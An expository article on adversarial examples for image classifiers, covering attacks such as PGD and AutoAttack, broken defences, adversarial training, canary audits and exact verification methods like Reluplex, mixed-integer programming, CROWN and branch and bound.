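Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. The margin of a ReLU network has many separate low points, and gradient steps can end in one of them while a negative margin lies elsewhere in the allowed set. If the margin were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the image, gradient steps would lead to its lowest value, and an attack that stopped above zero would show that there was no adversarial example to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, note that even an impractically large number of PGD steps or random samples cannot guarantee finding an adversarial example that exists. Even on small networks, there are images for which PGD finds no adversarial example and the best verifiers fail to prove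 that none exists.

A stronger attack can find many adversarial examples that a decent one misses. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 for one training method, but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for about nine in every hundred test images.

An attack can also fail because its gradients are misleading. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) built a classifier that compares each image's features with a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class. It computes some of the prototypes from the labels that an ordinary classifier assigns to a batch of images. A tiny change to an image can switch one of those labels and move the prototypes abruptly, so a gradient computed before the jump no longer points in a useful direction. A version that relied only on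 these prototypes seemed robust in early tests, but Wang found that the robustness was an artefact, because attacks on the underlying ordinary classifier still worked.

### Broken defences and stricter tests

Researchers call this problem gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers who knew everything about the network, but none came with a proof that it could. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two both used adversarial training.

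"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes a way around each method of hiding the gradient. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attack runs that step unchanged in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a defence makes random choices, the attack averages the gradient over many draws. If gradients vanish or explode in a long computation, the attack rewrites the problem in different variables.

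After that, reviewers expected adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the particular defence. Designing them well proved difficult. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until the chosen attacks fail may only have found a network on which those attacks work badly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks until someone improves those attacks or merely tunes them better.

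RobustBench responded by running AutoAttack on every model and restricting which models can enter. According to Huang, Chen and Lin, it excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. Three defences on its leaderboard each classify between 89% and 94% of unaltered test images correctly, but less than 0.3% after AutoAttack alters them.

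AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of other models besides the leaderboard's second-ranked one. One of them, which adds an unusual block to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% when evaluators tested it on adversarial examples made for the existing network. Another model fell from 18.50% to 7.40% in an evaluation that included 30 restarts of the Square attack. Designers could also adapt their defences to AutoAttack itself. RobustBench acknowledges this risk and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

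Randomised defences remain hard to compare with other defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tests one with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, and cautions that the results are not directly comparable with standard leaderboard scores. AI systems may take over some of the work of designing attacks, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can break defences on their own.

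### Training against the attack

Adversarial training survived the 2018 tests, and every competitive model on RobustBench uses it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017, as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner part searches for the allowed version of each training image with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on those versions. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the originals. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

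PGD perturbs each image to raise the classifier's loss, but it does not necessarily find the worst perturbation. As Brau and colleagues point out, training on these images therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss can stay high while this bound falls, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the classifier is robust.

Faster versions of adversarial training replace PGD with a single gradient step. Sometimes the network learns to resist that step but remains defenceless against stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* compared four fast methods at a budget of 12/255. Two of them ended with clean accuracies of 80.23% and 61.65%, but both scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. The method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) originally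 collapsed in half its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% at 8/255.

Many of the strongest models use a variant called TRADES, which applies the ordinary loss to the clean image and adds a penalty if the output changes under attack:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

KL measures how far the ten class probabilities move, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied $\beta$ from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%, while accuracy under attack peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$.

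### The best attack accuracy so far

Most of the recent gains have come from training on synthetic photographs made by diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations. WideResNets are wide convolutional networks.

| Network | Source | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ordinary training | RobustBench | 94.78% | – | 0.0% |
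| WideResNet, Madry and colleagues | RobustBench | 87.14% | – | 44.04% |
| WideResNet, no synthetic images | Huang, Chen and Lin | 84.62% | 78.58% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet, 20 million synthetic images | Huang, Chen and Lin | 92.44% | 88.38% | 67.31% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million | Huang, Chen and Lin | 94.35% | 91.10% | 71.31% |
| The same, also trained to match a diffusion model's features | Huang, Chen and Lin | 95.13% | 91.74% | 72.03% |
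| WideResNet, 300 million | RobustBench | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |
| Larger vision transformer, synthetic images | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | – | 74.97% |

The networks differ in size and training time as well as data, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of synthetic images. Wu and colleagues tested that effect on a single architecture. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% when it was trained only on CIFAR-10 and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic.

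That fits Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning needs more data. It is still puzzling that the synthetic images help, because the diffusion model in this recipe needs no additional real photographs and its images therefore add no new observations. Huang, Chen and Lin suggest that image quality may not be the main reason they help, and cite evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones.

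The 74.97% from Wu and colleagues is the highest of these results under the standard test, though RobustBench had not listed the model by April 2026. Longer training accounts for much of this result, since the same architecture reached 72.17% with a fifth as many passes through the data. The model mislabels about 4% of test images before they are altered, and AutoAttack makes it mislabel another 21%.

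Wang has reported a higher figure, 76.4%, for a leaderboard model refitted with a mixture of batch prototypes and more stable ones, compared with 74.1% for the original model in the same test. But the test covered a quarter of the test images and used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. The network's prediction for one photograph also depends on the other photographs in the batch, which the definition of robustness at a single image does not allow for. The 76.4% is promising, but it is not directly comparable with the record of 74.97%.

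Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* compared leaderboard models at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the directly matched leaderboard models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on those images.

### Planting canaries

Attack accuracy is an average over the test set, so it gives little information about the most vulnerable images. In November 2026, Yoojin Jung and Sebastian Szyller proposed a way to test these images in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors add unusual records, called canaries, to the training data and test what can be learned about them from the model.

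Their main experiments work as follows:

1. They train a reference network on CIFAR-10 with the defence they want to audit. For each training image they find the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score, and estimate the smallest margin within the budget as $m(x) - \epsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$.
2. They take the 1% of training images with the lowest estimates and replace each correct label with the runner-up. The images themselves do not change.
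3. They train a new network on the altered data with the same defence, and keep the canaries to which it gives the planted wrong label.
4. They run 20 steps of PGD on each of these canaries, trying to restore the original label within 8/255.

| Defence | Ordinary test images flipped | Canaries that took the planted label | Of those, canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
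| MART, which emphasises misclassified images | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The defences look nearly the same on ordinary images but differ widely on canaries. Many canaries could also be restored with much less than the full budget. With standard adversarial training, PGD restored 61.13% of the canaries at 4/255. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluations can miss systematic weaknesses.

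The gap between 36.82% and 91.10% overstates what the usual tests miss. An ordinary attack pushes an image away from its correct class, whereas restoring a canary pushes it back towards that class, and thousands of correctly labelled training images make that easier. The audit's results for randomly chosen canaries support this reading. Only 13.40% of them took the planted label, but PGD restored 85.07% of those that did. Relabelling an image seems to make it easy to restore even if it was not close to a boundary beforehand. The audit is stronger evidence that defences with similar averages can behave differently on atypical images than it is that PGD has overlooked flips on ordinary ones.

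They also audited two defences that give each image a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably cannot change. The canaries received much smaller radii than ordinary images. For one defence, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. PGD restored some canaries under both defences, but never with a change inside the certified radius.

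## How can the search for an adversarial example be made exhaustive?

A gradient attack tests a few hundred or a few thousand images near a photograph and may miss the one that matters. An exhaustive search has to answer a yes-or-no question about the whole allowed set: does it contain an image whose margin is negative? For a photograph $x$ and an ℓ∞ budget $\epsilon$, the question is whether any $x'$ satisfies

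$$\max(0,\,x_i-\epsilon) \le x'_i \le \min(1,\,x_i+\epsilon) \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,3072, \qquad m(x') < 0.$$

Some formulations also count a tie, a margin of exactly zero, as a failure.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) poses the query as a set of conditions that either has a solution or does not. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) instead minimises the margin and checks the sign of the result. The search can stop before it reaches the exact minimum, because a negative margin shows that an adversarial example exists and a proven lower bound above zero shows that none does.

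### Why listing the images fails

When pixel values are whole numbers, the set of images within a budget is finite, so a computer could in principle run the network on each one. But a budget of 2/255 allows roughly 10^2147 images, and a computer testing a trillion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10^30 of them.

An exhaustive search has to rule out whole regions of images at a time, because the definition of robustness includes fractional pixel values and so covers infinitely many images. Testing only the extreme images, in which every value moves by the full budget, would still take 2^3072 tests, or about 10^925. It also would not prove robustness, because the margin of a ReLU network can be lowest between these extremes.

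### Searching in steps: DLV

Huang and colleagues made an early attempt on CIFAR-10 with DLV (Deep Learning Verification), the tool that produced the altered automobile pictures. For images, DLV usually starts in a hidden layer. It selects the values furthest from the layer's average, because changes to these are more likely to change the label, and draws a box around them. It then moves through the box in fixed steps, raising or lowering some of the selected values and checking the label at each step.

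When changing the values in a hidden layer changes the label, the result counts only if some image produces those values. DLV looks for such an image by working backwards through the network with Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no image fits, DLV discards the candidate. If a layer yields no label change, DLV moves one layer deeper and uses steps that can retrace the earlier ones in smaller stages.

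Even two options for each of 500 values would still give 2^500 combinations, or about 10^150. DLV reduces this number by splitting the values into small groups, with five values each in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and searching each group separately. That leaves 100 searches of 32 combinations each, but this approach assumes that the groups affect the label independently.

On the CIFAR-10 network, Huang and colleagues let DLV change up to 500 values in the first hidden layer, each by one unit up or down. Finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image on a laptop. In another trial, they gradually raised this limit from 25 to 145 values. The label stayed the same until the last image in the series, which the network labelled a truck.

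These limits apply to hidden values, so they do not correspond to a pixel budget such as 2/255. That helps explain why people can recognise the changes in the altered pictures.

Huang and colleagues prove that DLV finds an adversarial example whenever the region contains one, provided that the steps cover the region and are minimal, meaning that no step skips over a label change between its two ends. They acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. For images, steps of one unit would be small enough, but taking them all would again mean listing every image. In practice, DLV uses a looser rule that lets the steps in a deeper layer land near the earlier ones instead of exactly on them.

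An example from the DLV paper shows how coarse steps can miss a label change. It uses a small network trained to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. Around one point, DLV tested the eight neighbours on a grid with a spacing of 1 and found no label change, although the region contained points with a different label. It found a change only after moving to the first hidden layer, where the steps were finer.

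### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier, which can settle every query given enough time, has to reason about exactly the outputs that the allowed images can produce. As Tjeng and colleagues describe it, an incomplete verifier reasons about a larger set that contains those outputs. If the larger set includes a negative margin, the verifier cannot determine whether an allowed image produces it, and the query stays undecided. Complete verifiers also leave queries undecided when they hit a time limit, but a longer run can settle more of them.

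Tjeng and colleagues list DLV among the incomplete methods because it discretises the search space. Bunel and colleagues call it unsound, their term for methods that can disprove robustness but cannot prove it. "Unsound" fits the curve example better, because DLV's first pass reported that region safe, whereas an incomplete verifier would have left it undecided. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, likewise object that DLV's verdict of "safe" holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region around them.

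### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues' own method, Reluplex, covers the input region without gaps between points. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. In a ReLU network, everything except the ReLUs is linear. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. It starts from values that violate some of the conditions and repairs the violations one at a time.

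An example is a network with one input $x$ and two ReLUs. The first receives $x$, the second receives $-x$, and the network adds their outputs. The query is whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

| Repair | x | First ReLU, in → out | Second ReLU, in → out | Network output | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | Output is below 0.5 |
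| Raise the output and the first ReLU's output | 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 | First ReLU should output 0 |
| Raise the first ReLU's input | 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 | Its input should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 | Second ReLU's input should be −0.5 |
| Lower the second ReLU's input | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, with $x = 0.5$. In a robustness query, the final values would spell out an adversarial example.

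Each repair can cause a new violation, so the process might never end. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases. In one, the ReLU is off, so its input is at most zero and its output is zero. In the other, it is on, so its input is at least zero and its output equals its input. If neither case has a solution, the original problem has none either.

With $n$ ReLUs, the splits could produce $2^n$ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them in practice because each split narrows the range of values that other ReLUs can receive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs determined the state of the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, the algorithm identifies which split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

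Reluplex was tested on 45 experimental networks for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so in the worst case the search must check about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Proving one safety property for 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing, and the search timed out on the other four. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler queries in 2 to 93 seconds, while Z3, given the whole network at once, solved none of them within four hours.

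Robustness queries took longer as the allowed change grew. At one test point, Reluplex proved in 6 seconds that no change of up to 0.01 could alter the network's advice, but proving this for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs instead of five, and usually far more ReLUs. Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex could handle practical image classifiers, because even their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLUs. The 2026 paper *Conv-Reluplex* adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the kind most CIFAR-10 classifiers use.

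### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

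The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses with three statements each, and asks whether some choice of true and false makes at least one statement in every clause true. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The results for $n$ clauses add up to $n$ only if the choice satisfies all of them. A verifier that can determine whether the network's output ever reaches $n$ therefore solves the puzzle.

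Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction has to force each input close to 0 or 1, which the original version did not do correctly. Katz and colleagues also offered a satisfying input as the short evidence, without showing that one can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off states of the ReLUs as evidence instead. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

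These results concern general properties of inputs and outputs, but *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that the special case of robustness around one image is also hard. Deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. Deciding that it has none is coNP-complete, so robustness probably has no short proof in general, and proving it may require covering a vast number of cases.

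Marro and Lombardi also show that finding weights that make a network robust at even one input is probably harder still. The problem belongs to a class that computer scientists expect to stay hard even if every attack query could be answered instantly. Marro and Lombardi see this as one reason why attackers have broken so many defences.

These are all worst-case results. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider how likely such networks are to arise from training. The theorems show that no verifier can be both complete and fast on every network unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. A particular CIFAR-10 network may still be easy to verify.

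### A ReLU as four inequalities

Tjeng and colleagues translate the query into a form that commercial optimisation software already accepts, a mixed-integer linear program. It consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, and suppose that $z$ lies between a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$ for every allowed image. A binary variable $a$ records whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0), and four inequalities do the rest:

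$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

With bounds of −1 and 3, the last two inequalities become $h \le 3a$ and $h \le z + 1 - a$. The table shows the check for both values of $a$.

| | a = 0 (off) | a = 1 (on) |
|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 3a | h ≤ 0 | h ≤ 3 |
| h ≤ z + 1 − a | h ≤ z + 1 | h ≤ z |
| Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z | h = 0, and z is between −1 and 0 | h = z, and z is between 0 and 3 |

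These are the two pieces of $\max(0, z)$. An input of 2 forces $a = 1$, because $a = 0$ would require $h$ to be both at least 2 and at most 0, while an input of −0.5 forces $a = 0$. When the input is 0, either value of $a$ gives the same output.

The bounds have to be correct. If the lower bound were −0.5 when some allowed image gives −0.8, the program would exclude that image, and the search could miss an adversarial example. Bounds that are too wide do not cause errors, but they can slow the solver down. For one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair of bounds with a symmetric pair (for example, −1 and 3 would become −3 and 3), and the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

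The rest of the network needs no binary variables. The multiplications and sums in each layer are linear equations, and an ℓ∞ budget sets a lower and an upper limit on each pixel value. The condition on the margin is also linear if the solver checks one wrong class at a time, for instance whether truck can outscore automobile. A solution to the program contains the pixel values of an adversarial example, and a proof that it has no solution is a certificate.

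### What remains when every ReLU is fixed

Only the binary variables make the problem hard. Once each has a value, every ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through, so the network becomes a single linear formula. The images that produce this pattern of states satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Finding the lowest margin among those images is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with thousands of variables.

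A small example from Bunel and colleagues shows the full search. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between −2 and 2, and their sum $s$ therefore lies between −4 and 4. The network computes

$$-\max(0, s) - \max(0, -s),$$

and the task is to prove that the output always stays above −5. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states:

- If only the first is on, $s$ is between 0 and 4 and the output is $-s$, which is at least −4.
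- If only the second is on, $s$ is between −4 and 0 and the output is $s$, again at least −4.
- If both are on or both are off, $s$ must be 0, and so is the output.

The lowest possible output is −4, so the property holds. The four cases cover infinitely many inputs without testing any individually. A cruder method might bound each ReLU separately. Each can output up to 4, which gives a lower bound of −8 for the network and leaves the question undecided. This bound is too low because the two ReLUs cannot both output 4 at once.

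For a network with 300 uncertain ReLUs, the same procedure could require 2^300 linear programs. Practical solvers avoid most of them by bounding many combinations of ReLU states together and discarding groups that cannot contain a counterexample.

### The smallest change that flips the label

A complete verifier determines whether an adversarial example exists within one budget, and repeated queries can find the smallest budget at which the label flips. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and used the distance of the adversarial example it found as an upper limit. The lower limit started at zero. Reluplex then searched for a closer example at a distance between the two. If it found one, the upper limit fell, and if it proved that there was none, the lower limit rose. The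 search ended when the limits were less than 0.001 apart, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. If the upper limit starts at 0.042, halving the gap each time takes six queries.

The experiments used MNIST, because Reluplex could handle only networks with a few hundred ReLUs. The network had three layers of 24 units and labelled 97% of digits correctly. Each run tried to turn one of ten test images into one of the other nine digits, which made 90 runs in all. The experiments then repeated these runs on a copy of the network that had gone through adversarial training. They measured distance in the ℓ∞ norm and in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

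| Network and norm | Runs finished | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean smallest distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack came close to the optimum on average, but not on every image. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the smallest changes were 21% to 47% below those the attack found. In the worst cases, the first gradient steps led away from the nearest adversarial example. Random starting points did not help much.

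The same method can test a defence against every possible attack, including future ones. Reluplex finished on both the original and the adversarially trained network for 35 image-and-target pairs in the ℓ∞ norm. Adversarial training raised the mean smallest distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. For 7 of the pairs, however, it reduced this distance by 12.8% on average.

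The 35 pairs are probably not typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished runs but 0.063 for all 90 runs, so the finished runs were mostly those with a nearby adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network, where the distances were larger. They checked whether fewer of that network's ReLUs switched state between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference.

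With the mixed-integer encoding, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest ℓ∞ changes that flip the label on MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex did. Marro and Lombardi later compared the distances found by a pool of seven attacks with the exact smallest distances on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool's distances were on average between 2.04% and 4.65% too large. If an attack overestimated every distance by 4.65%, at a budget of 2/255 it would miss only images whose smallest label-flipping change lies between about 1.91/255 and 2/255.

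## How do modern verifiers cut the search down?

A complete verifier can discard a whole group of ReLU combinations at once if its lower bound on the margin across the group is above zero. Tighter bounds let it discard larger groups. When a bound is too loose, the verifier has to split the group and bound each part again.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand:

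$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin $m$ is 2.5, and each input can move by at most $\epsilon$. Depending on which ReLUs are on, $h_1+h_2$ equals 0, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ or $2x_1$. None of these can exceed $2\epsilon$, so the smallest margin is $2.5-2\epsilon$, and the label can flip only if $\epsilon$ is above 1.25. With thousands of ReLUs, there are too many combinations to check this way, so verifiers start with an estimate.

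### Interval bounds

The cheapest estimate passes a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Suppose that the values entering a layer lie within $r$ of a centre $c$. After the layer multiplies them by its weights $W$ and adds its constants $b$, the results lie between

$$Wc + b - |W|\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad Wc + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero.

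In the small network, both sums lie between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, so each ReLU outputs at most $2\epsilon$. Adding the two limits gives $h_1+h_2 \le 4\epsilon$, twice the true maximum. At $\epsilon = 1$ the bound on the margin is −1.5, which doesn't settle whether an adversarial example exists. As in Bunel and colleagues' example, the two ReLUs cannot reach their limits at the same input, but the intervals don't record that both sums depend on $x_2$.

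The same loss occurs at every layer of a deeper network. Computing interval bounds takes little more work than running the network, so they are attractive as a training objective. On ordinarily trained networks, however, they are usually far too loose to prove anything at the perturbation budgets used for CIFAR-10.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves the link to the inputs by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Let the ReLU's input $z$ lie between $l$ and $u$. If $u \le 0$, the ReLU always outputs zero, and if $l \ge 0$, it always outputs $z$, so neither case needs an approximation. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable, and

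$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The four inequalities in Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program give the same line if the binary variable can take any value between 0 and 1. With bounds of −1 and 3, the line is $\tfrac34(z+1)$, so at $z=0$ the relaxed ReLU can output up to 0.75, while the real one outputs 0.

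CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, uses these lines to work backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each output with its upper line if its weight is negative and with its lower line if its weight is positive. Both replacements can only reduce the total.
3. Write each ReLU's input in terms of the outputs of the layer before.
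4. Repeat until only the pixel values are left.

The result is a linear function $a^\top x' + b$ that never exceeds the margin. Over an ℓ∞ budget around the image $x$, its lowest value is

$$a^\top x + b - \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The last term is the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. For an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of $a$ replaces the sum.

In the small network, $l=-2\epsilon$ and $u=2\epsilon$, so each upper line is $z/2+\epsilon$. Adding the two lines gives

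$$h_1+h_2 \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\epsilon+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+\epsilon \;=\; x_1+2\epsilon \;\le\; 3\epsilon.$$

The input $x_2$ now cancels, as it should. At $\epsilon=1$ the bound on the margin rises from −1.5 to −0.5, which is closer to the true value of 0.5 but still below zero.

For a deeper network, a verifier must compute $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU before it can begin step 2. CROWN does this by treating each ReLU's input as the network's output and running the same procedure. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, point out that computing these intermediate bounds can easily become the slowest part of the calculation. Verifiers therefore tend to spend less computation on them and more on the final margin.

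### Optimised slopes

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is free. Any value from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, but some give a better one. CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead adjusted them by gradient steps to raise the bound as far as possible:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\min_{x'}\; L(x',\alpha),$$

where $L$ is the linear function that the backward pass produces. Researchers now call this method α-CROWN. An early stop does no harm to correctness, since every set of slopes along the way gives a valid bound.

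The slopes cannot improve the bound of −0.5, because both ReLUs reduce that margin and step 2 uses only their upper lines. Their effect appears if the same two ReLUs feed a different margin, $m' = 0.5 + h_1 + h_2 - x_1$. The lower lines then give

$$m' \;\ge\; 0.5 + (\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,x_2 .$$

At $\epsilon=1$, the lower bound is −0.5 whenever each slope is either 0 or 1. Setting both slopes to one half makes the two coefficients zero and raises the bound to 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

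Before α-CROWN, most complete verifiers passed the relaxed problem to a linear-programming solver, which finds the best bound for given intermediate bounds but is slow and runs poorly on graphics processors (GPUs). Xu and colleagues note that α-CROWN gives the same bound when its slopes are optimal. It can give a tighter bound than a linear program built on quickly computed intermediate bounds, because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute those bounds. It mostly uses the same matrix operations as training, so a GPU can compute bounds for many problems at once.

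### Branch and bound

When the bound stays below zero, the verifier divides the problem. On CIFAR-10, verifiers usually split an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases, as Reluplex does. They could also halve the range of a pixel value, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

The search keeps a list of unsettled cases. It takes a case from the list, computes a lower bound, and discards the case if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits another ReLU and puts both halves back on the list. It also runs the real network on some inputs and ends with a counterexample if one of them has a negative margin. If the list becomes empty, the search ends with a proof of robustness.

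At $\epsilon=1$, the search on the small network needs two splits.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No splits | −0.5 | Split $h_1$ |
| $h_1$ off | 0.5 | Discard |
| $h_1$ on | −0.5 | Split $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | 0.5 | Discard |
| Both on | 0.5 | Discard |

The smallest bound among the discarded cases is 0.5, so the network is robust at this budget. Three final cases cover all four combinations because the case with $h_1$ off includes both states of $h_2$. With $h_1$ on, the first split did not improve the bound. At (1, 1), the real $h_1$ is 2 and the relaxed $h_2$ can still be 1, so the bound stays at −0.5 until $h_2$ is split too.

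At $\epsilon=1.5$, the linear bound without splits reaches its minimum of −2 along the edge $x_1=1.5$. The verifier runs the real network at one end of that edge, (1.5, 1.5), and gets $h_1=3$, $h_2=0$ and a margin of −0.5, so the search returns this point as an adversarial example.

A gradient attack may miss the harmful region. PGD started at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both sums are −0.5, so both ReLUs output zero and the gradient is zero. The same happens wherever $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, a triangle that fills a quarter of the square, so a quarter of random starts fail. Restarts solve the problem in this network, since five random starts would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts. In a large network, the harmful region may be much harder to hit, and some researchers have used branch and bound itself to search for attacks.

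The choice of which ReLU to split first can greatly affect the number of cases. An early rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. De Palma and colleagues combine a similar estimate that takes little compute with fast bounds. Their splits led to far fewer cases than earlier hand-written rules and were competitive with rules that a separate network had learned through long training. Together with a GPU method that solves hundreds of relaxed problems at once, they cut average verification times by factors of up to 50. Xu and colleagues report a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic search with linear programming, but at most three times over the best recent verifiers.

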